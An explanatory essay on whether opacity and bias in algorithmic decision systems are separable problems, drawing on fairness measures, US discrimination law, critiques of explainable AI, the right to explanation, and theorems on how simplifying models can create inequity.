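# Are opacity and bias in AI systems separate problems?

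## What opacity and bias mean

Opacity and bias are two of the most common complaints about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or bail. A system is opaque to someone who does not know how it reaches its outputs, and people call it a black box when they can see only its inputs and outputs. A system is biased, in the sense used here, when it treats people or groups differently in a systematic way that is unfair or legally suspect. Critics often raise the two complaints together, but it is at least possible for a system to have one problem without the other, because opacity concerns what someone knows about the system, while bias concerns how the system treats people.

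Most of the systems in dispute are built with machine learning. Developers gather records of past cases and run a learning algorithm on them, instead of writing the decision rule themselves. The algorithm sets the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, so that the model's predictions fit the records. A bank might use the income, age and address of earlier borrowers and whether each of them repaid. The finished model then uses a new applicant's details to estimate the risk of lending to that person.

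### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies computing, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is secrecy, when a company or public body does not disclose how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is the complexity of the model. A model with millions of interacting parameters does not calculate in steps that resemble human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may be unable to explain a given output.

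These sources call for different remedies. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, sorts opacity along similar lines and points out that courts can already address secrecy by ordering a company to produce information, and lack of skill by calling an expert. Neither remedy works for what Chesterman calls natural opacity, which belongs to deep learning systems whose decisions nobody can explain in terms a human can follow. The example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. Its maker, Equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret. A Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS scores in justifying a six-year prison sentence for Eric Loomis, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how the program had reached them.

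Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys' definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. Zednik gives the example of a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants. The teller who enters the details, the engineer who maintains the model, the applicant, and the regulator who checks compliance with anti-discrimination law all need to know different things. A list of parameter values might satisfy the engineer but would be useless to the applicant.

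An AI system may be opaque to everyone, including its developers. Zednik observes that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but training sets the parameter values, and even someone who knows those values will find it almost impossible to follow how they combine. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) accordingly counts designers, along with users and regulators, among the people who may be unable to understand a system. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), large language models, which chatbots use, are opaque both in practice and in principle. "In principle" may be too strong, because on Zednik's reading of Humphreys, what an agent cannot know depends on limits of time, money and computing power, and better methods of analysis can push those limits back.

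### Disclosure, interpretable models and explanations

People usually call the remedy for opacity "transparency", but they use the word for quite different things. Disclosing code ends secrecy and may do little more. The code of a learning algorithm shows how developers fitted the model, but the model's behaviour depends on parameters learned from the training data. A reader who obtains those parameters as well still has to make sense of a complex model.

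An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Suppose a lender gives 10 points for every year in the same job, takes away 30 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant with six years in one job and one missed payment has 30 points. She can work out for herself that she won't get the loan, and that she would have got it without the missed payment.

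A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a complex model's output without changing the model. For example, the method may alter the inputs slightly and record which changes move the score most. Zednik describes this as an attempt to solve the black box problem, rather than avoid it by building models that are not opaque. The difference matters a great deal to anyone looking for bias, because the points table is the rule that decides, while a post hoc explanation only describes such a rule and can be incomplete or wrong.

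Some purposes may not require knowing how a system works. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) separates the technical task of revealing an opaque system's workings from the ethical risks of using the system while they remain hidden. It argues that figures on such a system's reliability can sometimes give users good grounds for accepting or overriding its outputs. Much of the evidence on bias also concerns how well a system works rather than how it works.

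### How a model acquires bias

"Bias" has a neutral technical sense as well as an accusing one. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define its most neutral sense as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, which may be statistical, moral or social. Their running example is a university's model for predicting which students will succeed. Such a model may fit past data without statistical bias and still be morally objectionable. They add that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, depending on who the students are and how the university uses the predictions, so a person cannot determine whether the model is biased by reading the code alone.

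Some writers call a process unfair simply because it is obscure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. That usage would make opacity a kind of unfairness by definition, leaving nothing to investigate. Whether opacity and bias are separate problems remains an open question if bias is understood in the comparative sense, as a matter of how one person or group fares relative to another. Philosophers dispute which differences in treatment amount to discrimination.

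Skewed records are the best-known way for bias to get into a model. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) described the problem to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reproduce the rejections, because the decisions serve as its ground truth for who is a good candidate. Records can also bias a model by leaving people out. Fazelpour and Danks mention a face dataset made of celebrity photographs. A model trained on it will probably perform worse on groups that are rare among celebrities.

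Bias can start earlier, when developers choose what to predict. They can't directly measure whether someone is a "good employee" or a "successful student", so they must pick something measurable to stand in for it. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that measures success by first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, admissions decisions based on predicted first-year grades may harm them in a way that decisions based on predicted second-year grades would not. If the university used the same predictions to decide whom to offer extra support, the predictions could benefit minority students.

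Bias can also come from proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute such as race or sex. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also indicate race, and Evolv dropped it. Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept it. They see no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. Deleting the column marked "race" does not solve the problem, because the proxy remains. Improving accuracy does not solve it either, because this kind of proxy causes harm by correctly predicting what the employer wants to know.

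None of these faults requires a complicated model. If a lender fitted a simple points table to tainted records, the table would have the same defect, and the defect would be visible.

### Legal terms and fairness measures

US employment law distinguishes two theories of discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as the National Law Review explains. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on a protected group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. Barocas and Selbst summarise a disparate impact case in three steps. The plaintiff shows the disproportionate effect, the employer may reply that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, and the plaintiff may answer with a less discriminatory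 alternative.

A common statistic for showing the effect is the selection rate, the share of a group that a procedure picks. Suppose a CV-screening program passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women on to interview, giving selection rates of 50% and 30%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the ratio for women is 30/50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a warning sign, because the employer may have an adequate justification, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove that the procedure is fair.

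The rule may not last. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse-impact requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, no final rule had appeared when its article was written, but the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Liability for disparate impact would survive the guidelines, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, and the rule's arithmetic is useful in any case.

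Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. The false positive rate measures one kind of mistake. It is the share of people without the predicted trait whom a tool wrongly flags. If 200 defendants in one group do not reoffend and the tool had marked 80 of them as high risk, the rate is 40%. If it had marked 40 of 200 such defendants in another group, the rate is 20%, and people in the first group who do not reoffend are twice as likely to be wrongly marked as high risk.

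The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Brian Hedden, defines a tool as calibrated within groups if, in each group, the people who receive a given score have the predicted outcome at a rate equal to the score. For example, seven in ten defendants with a score of 0.7 should reoffend, among both black and white defendants. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups, so a finding of bias can depend on the measure used.

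None of these figures requires looking inside the model. A selection rate requires only the decisions and each person's group. The false positive rate and calibration also require the eventual outcomes, which may not exist. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a lender publishes a rule that rejects everyone from six listed postcodes. Most people living there belong to one racial minority, and the lender has no evidence that they repay less often than anyone else. The rule is transparent, since anyone can read it, but it is still biased.

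Suppose the lender now replaces the rule with a neural network from a vendor, who trains it on the lender's past refusals and keeps its workings secret. The network scores applicants from the same six postcodes so low that nearly all of them are refused, and they see only the refusal. This system is biased and, to the applicants, opaque, but people in the six postcodes get about as few loans as they did under the rule.

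A school with more applicants than places admits children by lottery. It holds the draw in private and publishes only the winners' names. The procedure is opaque because parents cannot see how it works, but it is unbiased because every child has the same chance. If the school held the same draw in public with numbered balls, the procedure would become transparent without changing any child's chances.

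A reader knows that the sealed lottery is fair because fairness is a premise of the story, but a parent outside the locked door does not. A single list of winners may look the same whether the draw was fair or rigged, though several years of lists might reveal a rigged one.

### Five questions in one word

To say that opacity and bias are "separable" can therefore mean several things. When discrimination emerges from the data without anyone having chosen it, Barocas and Selbst warn, it can be unusually hard to identify the source, to explain the problem to a court, or to remedy it. Those are distinct difficulties, and a closed box need not make all of them worse. It also matters to whom the box is closed, because an applicant, a regulator and a vendor start from different knowledge. "Separable" contains at least these questions:

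1. Can either problem occur without the other? In invented cases it can. Whether real systems divide the same way is a matter for evidence.
2. Can anyone detect bias while the box stays shut? With the secret lender, a comparison of refusal rates across postcodes would be a start.
3. Can anyone trace the bias to its cause? The network may be copying old refusals, relying on postcode as a proxy, or predicting a badly chosen target, and the refusal rates could look much the same in each case.
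4. Can anyone repair it? The lender could lower the pass mark or stop using the network without understanding either, but a fix aimed at the wrong cause may not hold.
5. Can the people affected challenge it? A rejected applicant needs grounds that a court or regulator will accept, and the information that would supply them may be in the hands of the lender or its vendor.

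## Arguments for joining the two concerns and for separating them

### Why people raise them together

People who suspect that an AI system discriminates will want to look inside it, so a complaint about bias easily becomes one about opacity. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) mention the common fears that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect.

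US regulators joined the two concerns more closely in April 2024, when nine federal agencies, including the Justice Department, issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*. It lists faulty data, poor design or use, and "Model Opacity and Access" as three sources of potential discrimination in automated systems. On opacity, the agencies wrote that the workings of many systems are unclear to most people, sometimes even to the developer, and that this often makes it harder to know whether a system is fair.

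The explanation doesn't quite fit the heading. Unrepresentative data can make a model discriminate, but difficulty in knowing whether a model is fair does not make it unfair. The agencies may have meant that bias lasts longer where nobody can find it. That is plausible, but it would make opacity a reason discrimination persists, not a source of it.

It is unclear whether the statement still reflects federal policy. In January 2026 the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew a different joint statement, on immigration status in lending, according to Mondaq's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw Joint Statement on Consideration of Immigration Status*. The Justice Department has since opposed the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines. Neither step revoked the 2024 statement, though both suggest that the agencies would write it differently today. The 2024 statement created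 no new duties, since the agencies were saying that existing law already covers automated systems. In an earlier joint statement from April 2023, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) signed with three other agencies, the CFPB said that a lender cannot excuse a violation by calling its technology too complex, opaque or new.

### Arguments for treating them as one problem

The most familiar argument for joining the two concerns is that opacity hides discrimination by proxy. A model can disadvantage a racial group without using race, by relying on an input such as postcode. People can notice this only by seeing which inputs the model relies on, which they cannot do if the model is opaque.

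The middle premise is too strong. A regulator who compares refusal rates across racial groups can notice the disadvantage without knowing which input produced it. Seeing the input may also not be enough. Evolv could see that its predictions relied on commuting distance, but recognising that distance as a proxy for race took some knowledge of American cities. The argument works better when nobody has compared outcomes for the affected group. A lender that doesn't record race can't compare refusal rates by race, and a test by race and sex will miss a disadvantage that falls on a group nobody thought to check. In such cases, a list of the model's most influential inputs might give the first hint of the disadvantage.

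Opacity may also prevent developers from diagnosing and repairing bias. To repair a bias permanently, a developer must know its cause. If the cause lies in how the model uses its inputs, and nobody can follow that process, the bias is likely to persist even after someone detects it.

A medical case makes this argument persuasive. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was real, because these patients monitored their breathing and came to hospital sooner, and staff considered them high risk and gave them faster and closer attention. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who could safely wait would have endangered them. Caruana's team concluded that a model should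 be simple enough for experts to check its rules against what they already know.

But the model could show only that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The reason was that hospitals treated asthma patients faster, which was a fact about hospitals and not about the model. Many causes of bias also lie outside the model, such as an employer's past rejections or a university's decision to measure success by first-year grades. An investigator with the training records and the developers' notes could find such causes even if nobody could understand how the model worked, so for these causes secrecy is a greater obstacle than complexity. Developers can also sometimes correct bias before finding its cause. A lender, for example, can retrain its model on better records and then check the new refusal rates.

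The argument about contesting decisions is that opacity shields biased decisions from challenge. The person affected can challenge a decision only if she can say what was wrong with it, and she can't say that without knowing how the system reached it. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies were using the tests to discriminate.

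Behm filed a complaint even though nobody had explained his rejections to him, so his case is a counterexample to the claim that a challenge requires an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have complained. An applicant who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. This seems right, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that opacity leaves challenges mostly to people with expert help or good luck. Someone whose file contains a typing error faces the same obstacle, so it isn't specific to bias.

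The kind of explanation also matters. Some explanations give a loan applicant only the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as £2,000 more in income. Selbst and Barocas object that this helps her try again but takes the lender's rule for granted. They add that the scholars who proposed such explanations concede that contesting a decision probably requires knowing the logic behind it.

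Another argument for joining the two concerns is that opacity and bias may be symptoms of one problem because they have a common cause. Nobody states the rules that a machine-learning model follows, so the model is hard to explain and can also absorb discrimination that nobody intended. Gabbrielle Johnson comes close to this view in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*. She names two obstacles for programmers who want to deal with bias that emerges from data: often nobody can give the rationale for a particular output, and the bias works through proxies.

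Johnson's own example, however, shows bias without opacity. She imagines a program that predicts from age alone whether someone is good with computers. It places a new person on a line among people who already have labels, then assigns the most common label among the nearest few. If most older people in the training data are labeled "bad with computers", a new older person will be too. Nobody wrote a rule against older people, and anyone could work through every step by hand. Learning from data was enough to produce the bias, but opacity would have required something more, such as millions of parameters or a company that kept the program secret.

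Bias can also arise without machine learning. Johnson mentions a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School, whose author had carefully analysed how the staff made their choices. In 1988 an inquiry by the Commission for Racial Equality found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. A common cause may well explain why large models are so often both opaque and biased, but fixing one problem wouldn't necessarily fix the other.

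### The case for separating them

Two counterexamples support treating opacity and bias as separate problems. A lender's published list of postcodes can be biased even though everyone can read it, and a school's sealed lottery can be fair even though no parent can watch it. Explanation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness. There seem to be real cases of both kinds. Amsterdam developed a welfare-fraud model openly and still found bias in it, while New York's inquiry into the Apple Card found no unlawful discrimination in credit decisions that puzzled customers.

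Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops interpretable models and post hoc explanations, have often been more hopeful. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles from 2016 onwards, starting from a database search in September 2022, and sorted their claims about explanation and fairness into seven typical ones. Some concern formal fairness, meaning mathematical measures such as equal selection rates. Others concern perceived fairness, meaning whether people think a system is fair.

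Deck and colleagues also separate observing unfairness from changing it. A developer may learn that a hiring model penalises career breaks, but the model will keep doing so until somebody alters it.

| What explanations supposedly do | Observing or changing | Main objection from Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Help to achieve fairness in general | Unspecified | Fairness has conflicting meanings, and outcome figures can show that a model meets a formal measure without any explanation |
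| Let people report on formal fairness | Observing | Low reliance on race or sex does not guarantee equal outcomes |
| Let people trace the sources of formal unfairness | Observing | The analysis presupposes a definition of unfairness and often strong assumptions about causes |
| Let people reduce formal unfairness | Changing | Removing differences between groups can make a model worse for the smaller group |
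| Inform people's judgement of fairness | Observing | Providers can choose or construct misleading explanations |
| Improve people's perceptions of fairness | Changing | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Changing | Common methods don't give reviewers the information they need to correct outcomes |

The claim about reporting on formal fairness is especially popular. The survey lists 61 articles that support it and ten that criticise it, including a few that do both. A typical method measures how heavily a model relies on race or sex and treats low reliance as a good sign. Deck and colleagues reply that low reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups.

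For example, suppose a lender's model rejects everyone from certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. Of 100 black applicants, 80 live in those postcodes, compared with 10 of 100 white applicants. The model gives race no weight, yet it accepts 20% of black applicants and 90% of white applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.22. Suppose a second lender wants equal acceptance rates, but past disadvantage has left one racial group with lower average credit scores. A single pass mark would accept fewer people from that group, so the lender uses race to set two pass marks, which the law may not allow. An explanation of each model would show that only the second relies on race, even though its outcomes are equal and the first model's are very unequal.

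The same confusion can make attempts to correct bias harmful. Hate speech uses different language depending on which group it targets, so a detection program that ignores those differences may work well only for the most common kind. Similarly, some university applicants can afford training and repeated attempts at admission tests and others can't, so the same score may predict different results in different groups. Deck and colleagues argue that a model may need to take group membership into account to treat these applicants fairly.

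Explanations can mislead people too. A company that can choose between several explanations that look accurate has an incentive to give the one least likely to expose a problem. One study in the survey found that people judged fairness largely by whether they got the outcome they wanted. Another found that explanations could raise people's trust even when the researchers had presented the model as unfair.

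The survey's counts measure how popular a claim is, not how often explanations expose bias in practice. Its technical objections mostly concern post hoc methods, so they don't rule out Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models from the start. Babic and Cohen (2023) similarly argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* that post hoc explanations are of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency. They recommend interpretable models where suitable, though this sometimes reduces accuracy. But an interpretable model can still contain the list of postcodes, so the counterexample to sufficiency still holds.

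### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

Even a simple, accurate description of a model may not show whether the model is fair. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can run the model in their head and predict its output for a given input. This is easier when there are few inputs, and when raising an input always moves the output smoothly, in the same direction and by a steady amount. A person can do this with the lender's points table described earlier, but not with a large neural network.

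A model is nonintuitive when people can follow its rule but can't see why the rule should hold. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. The rule is short and clear, but there is no sensible explanation for a link between fruit and shoes. Selbst and Barocas argue that critics have often confused nonintuitiveness with inscrutability, while laws and technical methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

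This matters for bias because people usually judge a rule by intuition. The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone who knew a little about asthma. Selbst and Barocas suggest that if the model had instead relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer, even an expert would have struggled to judge the rule. Similarly, a hiring model might favour applicants who use a certain web browser. Browser choice might be a sign of diligence, a proxy for age or income, or a coincidence in the data, and people can't tell which from the rule alone. Such cases are likely to recur, since people value machine learning partly for finding patterns they would not have expected. Allowing only causal relationships would not solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

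Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. For example, a record that the developers had tested whether browser choice was linked to age would help a regulator more than another description of the rule.

Selbst and Barocas still hold that explanation is necessary, though not sufficient, for most of the law's aims, whereas Deck and colleagues deny that it is a general precondition of fairness. They disagree less than it seems, because Selbst and Barocas want to evaluate the basis of decisions, which requires knowing what that basis is, while Deck and colleagues point to cases in which only the outcomes matter.

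### Unequal outcomes and forbidden reasons

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as bias. If bias is a pattern of outcomes, such as a large gap in selection rates between groups, anyone who knows the decisions and each person's group can measure it without knowing how the model works. Disparate impact law starts from such a pattern, and even the employer's defense may not require examining the model. An employer could defend a screening test by showing, from scores and performance records, that people with high scores do better at the job.

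If bias means treating someone worse for a forbidden reason, as in disparate treatment, outcome figures alone cannot establish it. Two employers might reject the same people, one because of their race and the other because of a genuine licence requirement. On this view, a decision can be biased even if the prediction behind it is accurate. Chesterman argues that we would not tolerate a judge who gave people of a particular race longer prison sentences because of a statistical model, and that we should not accept this from an AI system either. He worries that opacity helps to hide such decisions.

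An investigator who can submit test cases to a closed system can get some evidence about the reasons for its decisions by sending the same application twice, changing only the applicant's stated sex. If the result changes, sex affected it, but if it doesn't, the system may still be using a proxy for sex. Deck and colleagues also report a deeper objection, that one can't always change a person's sex on paper and leave everything else the same. Taking a career break or attending a women's college is part of what being a woman has meant socially, so an application that keeps these details but changes the sex may not describe a realistic man.

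Inspecting the model may not reveal the reason either. Suppose a landlord rejects applicants from six postcodes to keep out a racial minority. His list of postcodes would be identical if he had chosen them because of a series of burglaries, so nobody could learn his reason by reading it. The forbidden reason is in his head, and perhaps in his emails. Under a reason-based definition, then, an investigator has to know something about the reasons behind a system, but the missing information may be more about its designers than about the model.

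### The comparison with human deciders

It is also hard to establish why a person made a decision. A manager who turns down a woman can say that the other candidate had more relevant experience, and may believe it. Nobody can have the same manager judge her application afresh with a man's name on it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that this ambiguity often makes it hard for the legal system to tell whether anyone has discriminated, and that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can run the same application through a program repeatedly with small changes. The investigator can also examine what the developers chose to have the program predict and which records they chose for it to learn from.

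Their claim depends on appropriate legal requirements. If a vendor keeps no records and refuses access, its system is hardly easier to check for bias than a human manager. If the requirements are in place, someone with access and a computer can run test applications through a neural network without being able to follow its calculations. A model can therefore be complex and still have the kind of transparency that Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind, as long as it isn't kept secret.

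The comparison has led to a separate dispute over whether machines should meet a stricter standard of transparency than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) doubt that they should. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and suspect that people hold automated systems to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how well they understand one another. Johnson's account of implicit bias supports part of this view. She argues that a person can treat others in line with a stereotype that is not among the person's beliefs, much as the program that sorts people by age contains no rule about older people.

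Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research The Psychologist reported in March 2022, go further and argue that stricter transparency rules for algorithms than for less accurate humans might harm social welfare. The Psychologist's writer points out that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, which needs evidence for each use. An accurate algorithm could still be biased, as the example of commuting distance shows.

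On the other side, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are also practical reasons for a double standard. A prejudiced manager affects the applicants to one firm, but a vendor's model may screen applicants for hundreds of firms, so the same person can meet the same fault at many of them. And if Kleinberg and colleagues are right that algorithms are easier to examine than people, society can more easily demand more of them. People's opacity might equally be a reason to demand better records from human decision-makers, and it doesn't show that a biased model is acceptable.

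### Whether an unexplained decision is a wrong in itself

Opacity might also wrong people in a way that doesn't depend on bias. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. Fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Her question would keep much of its force even if the model had rated every teacher correctly.

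Vredenburgh takes up this complaint and argues for a moral right to explanation, whatever legal rights may exist. She bases it on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She argues that this interest is weighty in institutions where some people have authority over others and the people below can't realistically opt out, because the institution either coerces them or controls something they need, such as credit. Bureaucracies can violate it without using a computer. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge.

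One objection is that a simple explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed one may be too expensive to prepare for each person or too difficult to understand. Vredenburgh answers that people are owed only a general description of the rules, with either the reasons for them or an account of how to satisfy them. Experts could help people use it free of charge. She cites an Australian government program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Someone who knew only this general method could spot the mistake without reading any code.

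Vredenburgh thinks that institutions of this kind need informed self-advocacy to be fair and legitimate. Her view therefore doesn't quite imply that an unexplained decision can wrong someone while being fair in every respect, though its outcome can be fair. An institution that kept everyone equally uninformed but always reached the right result would not be biased in the comparative sense, because it would treat no group worse than another, but on her view it would still wrong the people under it.

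Chesterman likewise holds that some decisions are illegitimate without a transparent process, and that the problems of opacity go beyond bias. His main example is court judgments, where a failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. By contrast, drug regulators approve drugs that do well in clinical trials even when nobody knows exactly how they work. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has value in itself, but find that value hard to measure or to weigh against accuracy and fairness when they conflict.

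Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg distinguish several possible meanings of the phrase, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, and argue that in most cases there is no such right. According to MINT Research's summary, they regard a general right as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from political power instead. He argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. His argument seems to apply more clearly to a welfare office than to a shop that uses an opaque model to arrange its shelves.

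## Mathematical results on simplicity, explanation and fairness

An interpretable model can contain a biased rule, as the lender's list of postcodes does. Simplifying a model can also create unfairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove two theorems to this effect in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. Because simplification is a common remedy for opacity, reducing opacity might worsen bias.

### A college that stops reading essays

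In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, a decision-maker scores applicants and admits them from the highest score down until the places run out. Each applicant has features, such as grades and the quality of an admissions essay. These determine the applicant's true value, which is whatever the decision-maker wants to select for. Applicants also belong to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. Two applicants with the same features have the same true value whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in how often their members have the valuable features.

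The theorems require a precise definition of this disadvantage. Here f(x) is the true value of someone with features x, and μ(x,A) is the share of the whole population that belongs to A and has those features, with μ(x,D) defined likewise for D. The condition is that if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x,A)/μ(x,D) > μ(x′,A)/μ(x′,D). In words, the better the features, the more A applicants there are for each D applicant who has them.

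A simple rule sorts people into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the others, and everyone in a cell receives the same score, the average true value of its members. A rule that uses only grades works this way, as does a short decision tree, which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions in turn. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge such a rule by the average true value of the people it admits, which they call efficiency, and by D's share of those admitted, which they call equity.

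Suppose 200 applicants to a college have good grades, 100 from group A and 100 from group D. Of these, 60 A applicants and 20 D applicants wrote strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a true value of 1, and the rest have a true value of 0.5. The disadvantage condition holds because A applicants outnumber D applicants three to one among those with strong essays, and D applicants outnumber A applicants two to one among the rest.

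The college has 100 places and stops reading essays. All 200 applicants now fall into one cell with a score of 0.7, so the college has to draw lots. On average it admits 50 people from each group, with an average value of 0.7.

Now suppose the college also looks at group membership. The A applicants have an average value of 0.8 and the D applicants 0.6, so a college that cared only about average value would give all 100 places to A applicants. It had no reason to favor them when it read the essays, because group membership added no information beyond the essay and grades.

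One of the theorems generalises this example to any rule that ignores group membership and has at least one cell containing people of different true values. Adding group membership to such a rule raises the average value of those admitted at some admission rates and never lowers it. It also reduces D's share at some rates and never increases it. The proof goes through the cells one at a time. Under the disadvantage condition, the A members of a mixed cell always have a higher average value than the D members, so splitting the cell by group moves its A members up the ranking and its D members down.

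Group membership can even become more useful than a feature that directly affects the outcome. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which an applicant is productive if she has at least two of three skills. Groups A and D are the same size, and each skill is held by 90% of A applicants and 10% of D applicants, independently of the other skills. If an employer hires half the applicants and can check only one thing about each, 91% of the hires are productive when it checks a skill, compared with 97% when it checks group membership.

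They compare this with "ban the box" policies, which stop US employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race. The policies removed information to help people with convictions, not to make decisions easier to understand, but the effect on employers' incentives would be the same.

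### Improving on a simple rule

The other theorem is that for every simple rule, some more complex rule is at least as efficient and at least as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both measures at some rate. For example, the college could read the D applicants' essays, admit the 20 people with strong ones, and draw lots for the other 80 places among the remaining 180 applicants, who have an average value of about 0.67 and include 80 from D. The expected average value of those admitted then rises from 0.70 to about 0.73, and the expected D share rises from 50% to about 56%.

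The general proof uses similar moves. If a cell contains both groups and mixes different true values, one can always take out either some D applicants who are better than the cell's average or some A applicants who are worse. Moving the D applicants up, or the A applicants down, improves both figures. The hard case is a rule in which every cell that mixes true values contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must score some A applicants above D applicants with identical features. Moving a few of these people to the rank their true value warrants again improves both figures.

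The better rule in the example treats people differently because of their group. An A applicant with a strong essay could lose the lottery while every D applicant with an equally strong essay gets in. If the groups are races or sexes, this could be disparate treatment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may instead reflect something like geographic disadvantage, which admissions offices already take into account, and that analysing a prohibited option helps show what is lost by prohibiting it.

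The theorem also doesn't imply that the most complex rule is the fairest. If the college read every essay, it would admit all 80 applicants whose essays were strong and fill the last 20 places by lottery. The average value would rise to 0.90, but D's share would fall to about 33%.

| How the college fills 100 places | Average value | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 0.70 | 50% |
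| Ignores essays but uses group membership | 0.80 | 0% |
| Admits strong D essays first, then draws lots | 0.73 | 56% |
| Reads every essay, then draws lots for the last places | 0.90 | 33% |

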